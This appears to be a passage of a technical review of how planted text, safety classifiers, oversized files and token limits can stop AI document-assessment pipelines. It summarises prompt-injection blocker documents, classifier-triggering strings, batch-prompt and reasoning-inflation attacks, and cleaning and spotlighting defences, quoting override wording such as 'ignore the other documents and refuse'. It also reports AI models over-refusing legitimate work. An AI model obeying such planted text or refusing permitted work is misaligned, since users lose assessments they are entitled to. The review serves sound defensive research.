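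In the Swiss test, with the statement about the supreme court, Apertus refused French paragraphs nearly eight times as often as German ones, so French-speaking staff would get less help with the same work. In the interviews about gun violence, the refusals disadvantaged the people whose experiences the research was supposed to record. Zhu and colleagues point out that this violence already disproportionately affects Black men, and that interventions depend on understanding what survivors say. Every refusal leaves the researchers with less of that testimony unless someone reads it by hand.

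Campbell and colleagues see a similar imbalance in security. Attackers can choose models without safeguards, while defenders at ordinary organisations usually have to use the approved ones, so refusals slow defenders but not attackers.

### Strict classifiers and verified users

The case for strict classifiers is that a missed request might help someone make a biological weapon, while a false alarm only wastes an honest user's time or produces a weaker answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds that harmful and useful work can look the same. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic snake venom. People who want to do harm can present their requests as research of this kind. Anthropic therefore blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin.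 It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, and says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

Whether this outweighs the harm to defenders depends largely on what attackers can get elsewhere. Blocking ordinary advice on securing a server achieves little, because many other models will give it. Anthropic's assessments suggest that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities they could not get anywhere else, which is a much better reason for a wide margin. It does not justify a small local model refusing to summarise a criminal judgment.

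Exemptions for verified professionals could reduce these accidental stops, but a claim in the prompt is weak evidence of someone's profession because an attacker can type the same words. Providers therefore check the customer's identity separately. Anthropic has one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. OpenAI has a programme called Daybreak, which requires individuals to have a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. It isn't available in every region, and even after approval some requests are still blocked or sent to another model. Customers who use the API must also select the exemption in their requests, so a pipeline that omits the setting may keep the standard safeguards.

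These programmes suit a security team better than a department that assesses other people's documents. A procurement officer reading a supplier's penetration test is not a defender in the usual sense, and OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems and data that the customer owns, operates or has explicit permission to test or analyse. The officer also needs much less from the model, because assessing the report doesn't require new attack code. An exemption for assessment alone could therefore be narrower and safer than one for a whole profession, but the provider would need a way to confirm that customers used it only for assessment.

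## Experiments in which planted text makes a system decline

Ordinary reports and court records can stop a model by accident. To measure how often deliberately planted text does so, researchers ask a system the same question with and without the text and compare the replies. Most of these experiments use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search a collection for passages related to a question and give them to a model to answer from. An assessment pipeline works this way if, for example, it looks up earlier correspondence with a supplier before it judges the supplier's new paper.

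### Blocker documents

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that adding a single "blocker document" could stop a retrieval system from answering a chosen question. One part closely matches the question so that the search finds the document. The other part leads the model to decline, for example by saying that it lacks the information or that a reply might be harmful. The search returned the blocker for its intended question more than 97% of the time and never for any other question. The model normally read it alongside four genuine documents.

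The attacker in this experiment can add and edit one document, put questions to the system and read its replies, but doesn't know which model the system uses. The attacker also needs the exact wording of the question, which can be found in advance if an assessor asks every supplier the same questions from a published checklist.

The researchers produced the blocking part in several ways. One was a plain instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse. Another was an automated search that kept altering a text in response to the system's replies, and ended with odd-looking text that contained no instruction. They tried 100 questions from each of two collections, one of Wikipedia pages and one of general web pages, and counted a success when the system had answered a question before the blocker arrived but not afterwards. These are the rates for the Wikipedia questions with one of the two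 search models:

| Model | Instruction to plead lack of information | Instruction to plead safety | Searched text, lack of information | Searched text, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 87% | 80% | 61% | 68% |
| Llama 2 13B | 87% | 61% | 60% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 47% | 67% | 73% |
| Vicuna 7B | 77% | 82% | 45% | 51% |
| Vicuna 13B | 86% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 21% | 34% | 45% |

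Most of the models followed an instruction to say they didn't know the answer more readily than an instruction to say that answering would be dangerous. In an assessment, a claim not to know is also harder to spot, because it looks like an ordinary finding that a supplier's documents are incomplete. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo write blocking passages, most of which contained no instruction. In the same setting, the passages designed to make a model say it didn't know worked between 20% and 53% of the time.

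All six models are small. Blockers built against them rarely worked on larger commercial models. They stopped GPT-4o mini at most 13% of the time, and GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 at most 9%. Blockers built directly against a commercial model did better in a test of only ten questions, preventing answers to three on GPT-4o mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes refused to answer even without an attack. For example, it would not say where *Sex and the City* takes place because the question triggered its filter for sexually explicit material.

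Shafran and colleagues also argue that models with better safety scores are easier to block. Llama 2 7B, the easiest to block, ranked as the most trustworthy and least toxic in one well-known ranking. This is plausible because a model that avoids giving offence has more reasons to decline. But the comparison covers only three models, and the ranking used a modified version of one of them. Other safety rankings showed no clear relationship.

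### What stopped the blockers

One defence measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of n tokens it is

exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

The searched blockers averaged about 291 and genuine documents about 16, so a filter could separate them fairly well. But it would probably let a plain instruction through, because a plain instruction reads like normal English.

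Rewording each question before the search cut the attack's success rate to between 2% and 16%. When there was no attack, this rewording caused the system to lose an answer in 5% to 14% of cases and gain one in 6% to 10%. Rewording the documents instead brought the attack's success rate below 10%, but an assessor could seldom accept that, because the exact wording of a contract clause or a policy may decide the verdict.

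Giving the model more genuine documents helped somewhat. When the system retrieved ten documents instead of three, the rate fell from 72% to 26% on Vicuna 7B, but only from 60% to 51% on Llama 2 7B. This helps little when the planted text is in the document being assessed, because no other document can replace that one.

Shafran and colleagues also tested StruQ and SecAlign, two methods of training a model to ignore instructions in the data it reads, on 20 questions each. On Llama 3 8B, StruQ cut the success rate of an instruction to plead ignorance from 55% to 15%, but the success rate of text found by search rose from 35% to 40%. SecAlign cut both to 5%. On the older Llama 7B, StruQ raised the instruction's success rate from 45% to 60%, so the researchers' claim that StruQ defeats planted instructions is too generous.

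*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack that avoids open refusals. It plants documents containing invented conflicts or ambiguities in the evidence, so that the model writes a fluent reply without committing itself to an answer. The paper reports such empty replies in more than 79% of cases and outright failures in fewer than 15%. The planted text reads naturally, so perplexity filters miss it. In a supplier assessment, the model might write a sensible paragraph about encryption without stating whether the supplier's encryption is adequate. Although the work dates from April 2026, most of it used Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, with limited tests on GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

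### Strings that trip a safety classifier

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, attacked the safety classifier instead. They looked for short strings that would make it block harmless requests, whereas the usual worry is that a classifier will miss harmful ones. They tested the strings mainly on Llama Guard, a family of open classifiers from Meta, using requests that included general questions, programming tasks, mathematics and reading comprehension.

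| Target | What the attacker can see | String at the end | At the start | At a random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Everything | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Everything | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Everything | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna 7B, a chat model | Everything | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Replies only | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
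| GPT-3.5 | Replies only | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Replies only | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

The percentages are the share of harmless requests that the target refused. Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to trigger than the first. Strings of about 30 characters, made only of English words, still caused Llama Guard 3 to block 97.4% of harmless requests.

These figures don't transfer directly to documents. In the experiment, the attacker tampers with a prompt template (the standard text that a user's software adds to every request), perhaps by breaking into a configuration file. A supplier can't do that, but it could put the string in its own paper, where a classifier would read it. Length is a bigger obstacle. The attack worked best on short requests, and the longest request was about 3,000 characters, whereas a supplier's paper of 6,000 tokens has roughly 24,000. Splitting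 papers into short pieces and classifying each one might recreate the conditions that favoured the attack.

An attacker also needs to know which classifier to target. Strings built for Llama Guard 3 made Llama Guard 2 block 65.8% of requests, the original Llama Guard 27.8% and GPT-4o 0.7%. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that GPT-4o resists the strings because it is a reasoning model, but OpenAI did not build it to reason at length before answering, so the explanation is doubtful.

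Two existing defences, one of which randomly alters the input, each made the attack less effective, but with either in place the classifier caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes another attack on guards, in which planted text delays them by making them reason at length.

### Forbidden subjects in retrieved passages

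Two studies from 2025 brought forbidden subjects into retrieval systems. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, planted passages that contain a harmful request and tell the model to turn its attention to it. The model then refuses the harmful request and never answers the user's question. With one planted passage per question, the attack had these success rates on three sets of questions:

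| Model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 97% | 69% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 69% | 45% |
| Gemini (an experimental version from late 2024) | 91% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 25% | 25% |
| Vicuna 33B | 65% | 32% | 26% |

The HotpotQA figures are probably a poor guide to other uses. Even without an attack, the system failed to answer 43% of the HotpotQA questions. The researchers removed those questions, but the system may have been barely able to answer many of the rest. The attack succeeded far less often on the other two sets.

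Rewording the questions did not help in the main test, where the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 rose from 94.7% to 97.1%. Removing duplicate passages failed because each planted passage was slightly different, and retrieving more passages made the attack more successful. A perplexity filter worked better because the planted passages read unnaturally where their parts joined.

Suo and colleagues attribute their results to the models' safety training, but the experiment can't fully confirm this. Their passages contain an instruction as well as a forbidden subject, and the researchers counted replies such as "I don't know" as successes along with refusals on safety grounds. The passages may have distracted some models from the question without triggering a safety refusal.

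Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) give cleaner evidence in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They paired harmless questions with three, five or seven passages, some harmless and some harmful, without adding any instruction to stop. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7%. The Llama model refused more often with more harmful passages, and was most sensitive to chemistry, then medicine and law. Cybersecurity had comparatively little effect, unlike at the student competition, where security work drew many refusals.

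Maskey and colleagues then adjusted the models' internal activity during each answer to push it towards patterns associated with safe answers. Refusals of harmless questions fell to 4.3% on Llama and to zero on Qwen. They chose the settings using part of the test data, which may have made the method look more effective than it is. Operators also can't adjust a commercial model this way if they can reach it only through an API.

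### Obeying and reacting

In these experiments, a model may obey a planted instruction to stop. The model or a separate classifier may instead react to the text's subject, even if the text contains no instruction. The mechanism affects what an operator sees and which defences can work.

| | Obeying | Reacting |
|---|---|---|
| What the text needs | Words that the model takes as an instruction | A subject or string associated with harm |
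| What the pipeline usually receives | An ordinary reply in prose | A refusal signal if a provider's classifier acted, or prose if the model itself declined |
| Training the model to ignore instructions in documents | Can help | Leaves the classifier as it was |
| Typical innocent cause | A policy or order that reads like a command | A security report, medical record or judgment |

The blockers that cite missing or conflicting evidence fit neither column well, because they work mostly by getting the model to accept a false claim. Suo and colleagues' attack uses both mechanisms, since the model must first follow the redirection and then refuse the request it is redirected to.

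In their August 2025 uploaded-file study, Lian and colleagues tested whether AI products follow instructions planted in documents. They uploaded their Word files through each product's normal web page and asked for something simple, such as a summary. Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed the planted instruction to report a fake file error. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity, Claude Sonnet 4 and ChatGPT with GPT-4o ignored it. However, Gemini and Perplexity followed an instruction to describe the document in slanted terms, so a product that ignored an instruction to stop could still follow other planted instructions.

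The published results give each product a pass or a fail, not a success rate. Kimi sometimes responded differently to identical tests, and its single mark does not show this variation. The researchers deliberately used simple wording and expected that tailoring it to a particular product might work better, so a pass is weak evidence that a product would resist a determined attacker.

Claude passed every test in that study, but its filter blocked the analysis of JFrog's malicious file. DeepSeek obeyed the text planted in the Word file but analysed the malicious file. A buyer who tests only whether a system obeys planted text, or only whether such text makes it decline, could therefore choose the wrong product. The tests took place about a year apart and probably used different versions, so they don't prove that systems less prone to one failure are more prone to the other.

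An operator can tell the mechanisms apart with four copies of a harmless document: one unchanged, one with an instruction to stop, one with a passage on a sensitive subject, and one with both. If the instruction alone stops the assessment, the model is following it. If the sensitive passage alone stops it, something in the system is reacting to the subject. If only the copy with both stops it, the instruction is probably directing the model's attention to the subject, as Suo and colleagues intended.

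Planted text that asks for a different task may prevent an answer at least as well as an instruction to stop. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for AI agents that handle tasks such as email, tested several texts meant to make an agent give up, including a simple request to stop, swear words, a demand to solve a captcha (a puzzle that tells people from programs), a request to send an offensive email, and a warning that the material was illegal to possess or use. None derailed the agent more than the benchmark's ordinary attack, which impersonates the user and asks for a different task first.

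Under that ordinary attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 69% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 78% to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no clear change, at about 34% in both conditions. These losses include agents that kept working but did the wrong task. In an assessment pipeline, an agent diverted this way could leave the document without a judgement, just as an agent that stopped would.

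### One item in a shared prompt

Some operators use batch prompting, putting several items in one prompt so that they pay for the shared instructions only once. The model then reads every item before it answers any of them, which it does not do in a provider's batch or a shared conversation.

Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, built 8,000 prompts of five questions each and hid an instruction in one question of each prompt to change all the answers. Some instructions were to add an advertisement or a link, and others were to alter the reasoning or the final answer. The success rate was 92.5% on GPT-4o, 69.8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 62.8% on Qwen2.5 7B. DeepSeek R1 reached 96.8% on a smaller sample. The attacks on reasoning reduced GPT-4o's accuracy in mathematics from 92% to about 25%. Doubling the number of questions to ten made little difference, and the instruction worked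 best in the first question.

A supplier whose paper shares a prompt with four others could therefore affect all five verdicts. Telling the model to treat every question independently reduced the attack's success rate to 46.2% on GPT-4o and 0.7% on Claude. When the planted text also included an instruction to ignore that defence, the rates rose to 80.9% and 1.7%. The researchers also trained a detector on the internal activity of two small models, and it identified attacked prompts with over 90% accuracy, even when the instructions were new to it.

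Most of these attacks changed the models' answers but didn't stop them from answering. But when Yue and Yao replaced the added text with hate speech, the success rate fell to 30.9% on GPT-4o and 10.1% on Claude, and most models refused some prompts. The researchers reasonably interpret this as greater alertness. In an assessment, though, refusing the whole prompt also leaves the other four suppliers without a verdict. Yue and Yao don't say how many prompts the models refused.

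Such a refusal can do more damage than one in a shared conversation, because all n papers can go unassessed wherever the trigger is. If each paper independently triggers a refusal with probability p, the expected share of papers lost is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.01 and n = 20, this is about 18%, compared with 10% in a shared conversation and 1% with separate calls. The calculation assumes that any trigger stops the whole reply. A model that declines one item and answers the rest would lose much less.

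### Results on 2026 models

Nobody appears to have repeated the blocker-document, classifier or uploaded-file experiments on models released in 2026. The commercial models in the first two were GPT-4o and others of the same age or older, and the products in the uploaded-file study date from 2025. *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which has the closest recent result on shared prompts, found that the other items in a prompt still changed how GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash treated a given item, although the effect was fewer refusals.

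The older success rates on small models probably overstate how often a current commercial model would obey an instruction to stop. Most blockers built for other models already failed on GPT-4o, and models seldom complied with planted prompts in the 2026 survey of web pages. But most models usually followed ICML's harmless hidden instruction that year. Nobody has measured where the compliance rate for a polite, plausible request to stop falls between those two results.

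A system's reaction is harder to predict from its model's age or ability, because it also depends on which classifier the provider chooses. JFrog's test shows that planted text could still trigger a classifier in 2026, and Anthropic's changes to Fable's safeguards show how much the threshold can move within a few months. Llama Guard became easier to trigger as Meta developed it, so an operator can't assume that a newer classifier will stop fewer legitimate documents.

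## Experiments on delay, document size and broken output

An assessment can fail even without a refusal. The model may miss the relevant passage in a long file, run out of time or budget before it reaches a verdict, or return an answer that the next program cannot read. Planted text can cause each of these failures, but so can a very long or badly organised document written in good faith.

### A hundred malicious scripts

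Cloudflare (2026) tested document size and broken output on a real assessment task. The company carries traffic for many websites and lets customers run small programs, called Workers, on its network. In March 2026 its threat researchers found a script containing thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, that told AI reviewers the code was harmless. Cloudflare uses language models to check Workers for abuse, so the researchers tested whether such comments work.

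A first round, on snippets of about 2,000 tokens, suggested that the comments backfired with most of the cheaper models. For the full study, the researchers took 100 scripts they had confirmed as malicious or abusive, including 52 for phishing and 35 for proxies. They inserted between 1 and 1,000 misleading comments at random points and gave the altered scripts to seven unnamed models, three "frontier" models and four cheaper ones.

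The study made 18,400 calls. Seven models, 100 scripts and 23 variants of each script come to only 16,100, whereas eight models would come to exactly 18,400. Cloudflare may have left one model out of its tables or run one twice. These are the results for comments in English:

| Comments as a share of the file | Valid results | Flagged as malicious |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 789 | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 2,528 | 53.3% |
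| 1% to 10% | 822 | 77.0% |
| 25% to 50% | 283 | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 439 | 98.9% |

Cloudflare concludes that a few comments nudge a model towards a harmless verdict, while a large number looks like fraud.

### Were the comments responsible?

Cloudflare's own figures on file size suggest a simpler explanation for most of the drop. A given number of comments makes up a smaller share of a larger file, so the group under 1% probably consists mostly of large files. The models did badly on large files even without comments:

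| Size of script | Scripts | Flagged with no comments | With 1 comment | With 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

The comments barely changed the overall detection rate. Weighting these rates by the number of scripts gives about 67% with no comments, 65% with one and 67% with twenty. Leaving out the 36 smallest scripts lowers the rate with no comments to about 51%, which is close to the 53.3% that Cloudflare attributes to subtle deception. File size may also explain the very high rates at the other end of the first table, because files that were more than a quarter comments were probably small, and the models already flagged 94% of the smallest scripts.

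The comments do seem to have misled one of the cheaper models. Its detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with 20 comments and was 72% with 1,000. File size can't explain this, because the model received the same 100 scripts each time. But the 90% is suspicious, because this model could take in only 376 KB, about an eighth of a 3 MB file. If it gave a valid answer for every script, it must have flagged at least 23 of the 33 largest ones after reading a small part of each. The test included no harmless scripts, so a model that called everything malicious would have scored 100%.

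The effect of size is much larger and harder to dismiss. It could have two causes, which Cloudflare's rates don't separate. The first is the models' input limit. None could take in more than 2.8 MB, so every script over 3 MB lost some text before any model read it, and Cloudflare had to shorten 47 of the 100 scripts for at least some models. The second is the amount of harmless code around the malicious code. Cloudflare reports that models overlooked malicious code that did fit, such as code for sending stolen data to the messaging service Telegram, when thousands of lines from ordinary software libraries surrounded it.

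A better model may find a passage that an older one overlooked, but it can't find a passage that the pipeline cut out. A supplier could push an awkward clause past the cutoff by attaching genuine product manuals, without any false or hidden text. An honest supplier might attach the same manuals to be helpful. In both cases, the verdict would look like any other unless the record showed how much of the file the model had read.

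### Replies that no program could read

At 1,000 comments, some of the frontier models, including two that Cloudflare identifies by number, returned garbled text or refusals instead of the required response format. Cloudflare tracked how often this happened but did not publish the rates, and it excluded malformed replies from its table of comment shares.

That exclusion makes sense for measuring how well a model judges the scripts it does judge, but it hides how many scripts the pipeline would have stopped.

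Cloudflare counts the first frontier model, for example, as improving because its detection rate rose from 67% with no comments to 76% with 1,000. If Cloudflare excluded malformed replies from those rates too, malformed replies to about 12 of the 100 scripts would be enough to erase the improvement, since 76% of 88 is 67. Readers can't work out the number of exclusions by subtraction either, because the table has no row for files that were 10% to 25% comments.

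The consequences of a malformed reply depend on the program that receives it. Many pipelines ask for JSON, a text format with labelled fields and matching brackets. If a bracket is missing, strict parsing code raises an error, which someone can investigate. Lenient parsing code may add the bracket and accept half a list of problems as the whole list. A program that flags a document only if the reply contains the word "malicious" would treat gibberish as a clean verdict. Cloudflare warns that an attacker could defeat an automated defence this way without deceiving the model, because the system never issues a block, but it names no attacker who has done so.

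### Why cost grows with the length of the answer

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but each token of its answer requires another pass through the model. For a prompt of m tokens and an answer of n tokens, the cost is roughly

a × m + b × n

where b is usually larger than a. Prices reflect this. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, a paper since updated with newer models, list GPT-5.5 Pro at $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens. The server also keeps intermediate results in memory for every token until the answer is finished, so a few very long answers can slow down everyone else's.

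Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes the tokens used for these steps as reasoning tokens, which are in addition to input and output tokens. Providers often hide them, so two identical verdicts can differ greatly in cost and delay with no visible sign of it.

### Prompts that keep a model writing

Two studies from December 2025 looked for short prompts that make a model write for as long as possible. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched for 20-token prompts, using only the length of each reply as a guide. The search for a Gemini prompt cost about ten cents. The prompts could drive all eight models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, to the researchers' limit of 4,096 tokens. Because the tests stopped there, they can't show whether any reply would have continued forever, although the paper's subtitle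 uses the phrase "infinite thinking".

The researchers then attacked their own server, which ran a small model on four graphics cards with a 2018 design. They sent ten prompts a minute, a rate that many services allow a single customer. After about 80 prompts, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed. In the worst case they report, throughput fell to 1% of normal.

Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, proposed a standard measure, the over-generation factor. It divides the number of tokens a model writes, L, by the size of its context window, C, the amount of text it can handle at once:

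OGF = L / C

They also counted stalls, which are runs that reached the 16,384-token output limit before the model ended its answer. They trained a program to write prompts that prolonged the output of Llama 2 7B, then tried it on four models, running each 1,000 times. Figures in brackets are for runs without the added text.

| Model | Average OGF | Stalls | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 2.70 (0.66) | 46.0% (2.3%) | 220 s (49 s) |
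| Llama 2 7B | 2.04 (0.36) | 28.7% (0.2%) | 289 s (40 s) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.52 (0.82) | 0.3% (1.8%) | 83 s (49 s) |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.50 (0.09) | 0% (0%) | 53 s (9 s) |

For an assessor, the stall rate is the most useful of these measures, because a stalled run doesn't end properly and may not produce a verdict. The over-generation factor is hard to apply to current models. Phi-3 mini wrote about 11,000 tokens on average, nearly three times its window of 4,096, but the same output from a model with a million-token window would score 0.011 and cost at least as much. All four models are small and old. The two Llama models differ in both size and chat training, so the table doesn't show which difference protected the larger one.

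Neither study hid its text inside a longer document. ThinkTrap's prompts also worked poorly on models other than the intended target. Most of these models wrote fewer than 800 tokens, although those trained on the same reasoning examples were more vulnerable. A supplier who didn't know which model would read the paper could not rely on such a prompt.

In a July 2025 experiment that more closely resembled planting text in a document, *When LLMs Copy to Think* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) added strings to program code that a model would repeat while analysing the code. The strings could trigger endless repetition or a false refusal. But the attack required full access to the model, which had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers tested it on one 35-line program. In the more realistic version of the test, they failed to make the model end its answer early. They estimated that it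 would take 80 days to compute a string that worked however the model phrased its reasoning, and more than 8,000 days to compute one that also worked across different instructions.

### Documents that make a model reason for longer

Kumar and colleagues planted extra problems in documents that a model would consult, so that it would work on them before answering the user's question. On simple reading questions, OpenAI's o1 used an average of 7,440 reasoning tokens instead of 160, or 46 times as many. On murder mystery stories, it used 7,710 instead of 1,300, or six times as many.

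The second result is probably the better guide to document assessment. Across all five sets of questions, the planted text added between about 6,400 and 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning, regardless of how much reasoning the original question needed. The multiplier was large where the original question needed little reasoning, so it would be much smaller for an assessor that already uses several thousand reasoning tokens on each supplier.

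When the files they worked from contained planted text, Claude Code used 1.1 to 2.8 times as many reasoning tokens, Codex about four times as many, and OpenCode, running the Kimi K2.6 model, 10 to 13 times as many. All three still passed every test of the code they wrote. Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kumar and colleagues read this as growing vulnerability, but newer models may reason for longer about everything. At the $50 per million tokens they give for Fable 5, 3,900 tokens cost about 20 cents, and a thousand such documents would cost under $200. Most organisations would therefore notice the delay before the extra cost.

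Contradictions can have a similar effect. In *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write documents that conflicted with the other evidence. GPT-5 used 13.1 times as many tokens on average, while Claude Sonnet 4 used 2.2 times as many and DeepSeek R1 1.9 times. When the search returned the planted document, about 75% of GPT-5's answers and 51% of DeepSeek R1's remained correct, so the abstract is wrong to say that the attack leaves the answers intact. An accidental contradiction between a supplier's policy and its annex might also slow an assessment, though nobody has measured by how much.

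### What a token limit can and cannot do

The obvious remedy is to limit the number of tokens a model may generate for each document. This works well for controlling total token use. Suppose a pipeline has a daily budget of 400,000 tokens for 100 papers that normally need 3,000 each. If four papers use 30,000 each, the total is 408,000 and the last papers in the queue go unassessed. With a limit of 6,000 per paper, the total is at most 312,000, and the other 96 papers are all assessed.

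A limit on output length doesn't guarantee that a service stays fast. In the ThinkTrap test on the small server, a limit of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and a limit of 256 still led to serious delays. Only a limit of 128 kept the service stable, and that is too short for most useful answers. With r requests a minute and a limit of B tokens, attackers can demand up to r × B tokens a minute, and the server keeps up only if it can produce that many. Ten requests a minute at 256 tokens each require about 43 tokens a second, so this server would have struggled with ten ordinary users too. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a large commercial service would perform.

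The researchers had more success on a bigger server by pausing each request after 1,024 tokens and sending it to the back of the queue. This stopped a single attacker from monopolising the machine, but legitimate requests that needed long answers took longer. The researchers expect the method to work less well against several attackers at once.

For an assessment, reaching the token limit is a larger problem than added delay and cost. In the OverThink tests on factual questions, o1 averaged 570 reasoning tokens normally and 7,150 with planted text, but its accuracy did not fall, so the user still got a correct answer, later and at a higher price. A limit of 4,000 tokens would have cut off a typical attacked run before it produced any answer. If an ordinary assessment needs T tokens and the limit is B, planted text has to add only B − T to prevent a verdict, so a tighter limit saves money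 but makes the attack easier.

Ordinary work can hit a limit too. In *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a developer describes a complex prompt that produced no answer text because reasoning had used up a limit of 2,048 tokens. In *Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down*, another developer suspected the same cause for occasional empty replies, which stopped being a problem after they raised the limit and lowered the reasoning setting. Both accounts are anecdotes, and neither involved an attacker. A pipeline can detect this failure by checking the reason OpenAI gives for an incomplete response.

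A document that reaches the limit still has no verdict, so the pipeline must either let it through (fail open) or hold it (fail closed). *From Shield to Target* found the same dilemma when planted text delayed the models that check AI agents' actions. A hard limit either let actions through unchecked or blocked legitimate ones.

Retrying with a higher limit would let the system finish assessing some long but harmless documents. If the first limit is 4,000 tokens and the second is 16,000, one document can use at most 20,000. Kumar and colleagues suggest deciding how much reasoning to allow based on the user's question, which the operator controls, because text in a document could otherwise cause the system to allow more. An assessor that asks every supplier the same questions could estimate the amount needed from past assessments, but a supplier with an unusually complicated business might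 need more.

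## Tests of input cleaning and of separating instructions from data

A token limit caps how much processing one document can use, but planted text that reaches the model can still prevent a verdict. Input sanitisation removes suspicious content before the model reads the document. Separating instructions from data leaves the content in place and tries to keep the model from treating it as a command. Researchers have mostly tested both methods by counting how often attackers get the result they want, which is weaker evidence about whether an assessment finishes than measuring completion directly.

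### Cleaning a document step by step

Before a supplier's paper enters the prompt, a cleaning program might take these steps:

1. Render the page as a reader would see it and keep only the visible text.
2. Normalise the Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. The program deletes invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, and replaces look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in an English word.
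3. Remove known reserved strings.
4. Strip comments from source code and web pages.
5. Flag sentences that address the assessor instead of describing the supplier.

The order of the cleaning steps matters because a search for a reserved string fails if there are zero-width spaces between its letters. Deleting a string can also create a new copy, because when one copy sits in the middle of another, removing the inner one joins the two halves of the outer one. The program can repeat the search and deletion until it finds no more matches, or replace each match with a visible marker, which also shows an auditor where the text was.

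| Step | What it misses | What it may destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only visible text | Planted text in ordinary type | Proof that the author hid something; dates and authors stored in the file |
| Normalise Unicode | Anything in ordinary characters | Names in other alphabets; Persian spelling, which uses an invisible character between some letters; the look-alike letter that exposes a fake web address |
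| Remove reserved strings | Any string not on the list | Little, except in a report about such strings |
| Strip comments | Text in the code itself, such as a message the program prints | Planted text that proves malice; a comment that switches off a security check |
| Flag text addressed to the assessor | Paraphrases, false claims and passages on forbidden subjects | Nothing if the program only flags; parts of policies and court orders if it deletes |

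The most serious loss from input cleaning is the evidence that something was hidden. If the program discards a supplier's white text, the model assesses the rest of the paper as though the supplier had been honest. Stripping the comment from a Hades package would also remove one of the clearest signs that the package is malicious. An assessor therefore needs to keep the original file and a list of what the program removed.

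Some formats are also harder to render than others. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes an open-source tool that carries out most of these steps on web-style documents. It does not yet handle PDF or word-processor files, which can hide text behind an image or off the page.

### Cleaning with a language model

Fixed rules miss paraphrases, so some cleaners use a language model to find planted instructions. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) trains one to copy a document while leaving out anything that doesn't belong there. In early experiments, the model sometimes deleted the planted text and then made up an ending instead of copying the rest. The developers added training examples that break off abruptly, so the model would learn not to complete them.

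For an assessor, an invented sentence can be worse than a missing one, because the supplier may fail for something it never wrote. A simple program can detect invented sentences by checking that every sentence in the cleaned copy appears in the original, in the same order. The method in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) removes whole sentences, which should avoid inventing any, though it may delete a genuine statement that shares a sentence with a planted one.

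A cleaning model has to read the planted text too. If the model runs on a provider's servers, a passage on a forbidden subject could trigger the safety classifier before the assessment begins.

### Marking the document as data

Spotlighting is the simplest kind of separation. The software puts markers around the document or changes its text in some regular way, and the system prompt tells the model to treat such text as data. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) reports that spotlighting's developers cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%, but warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marker can imitate it. Using a new random marker for every document makes imitation harder, but the model still has to follow the instruction to treat the marked text as data.

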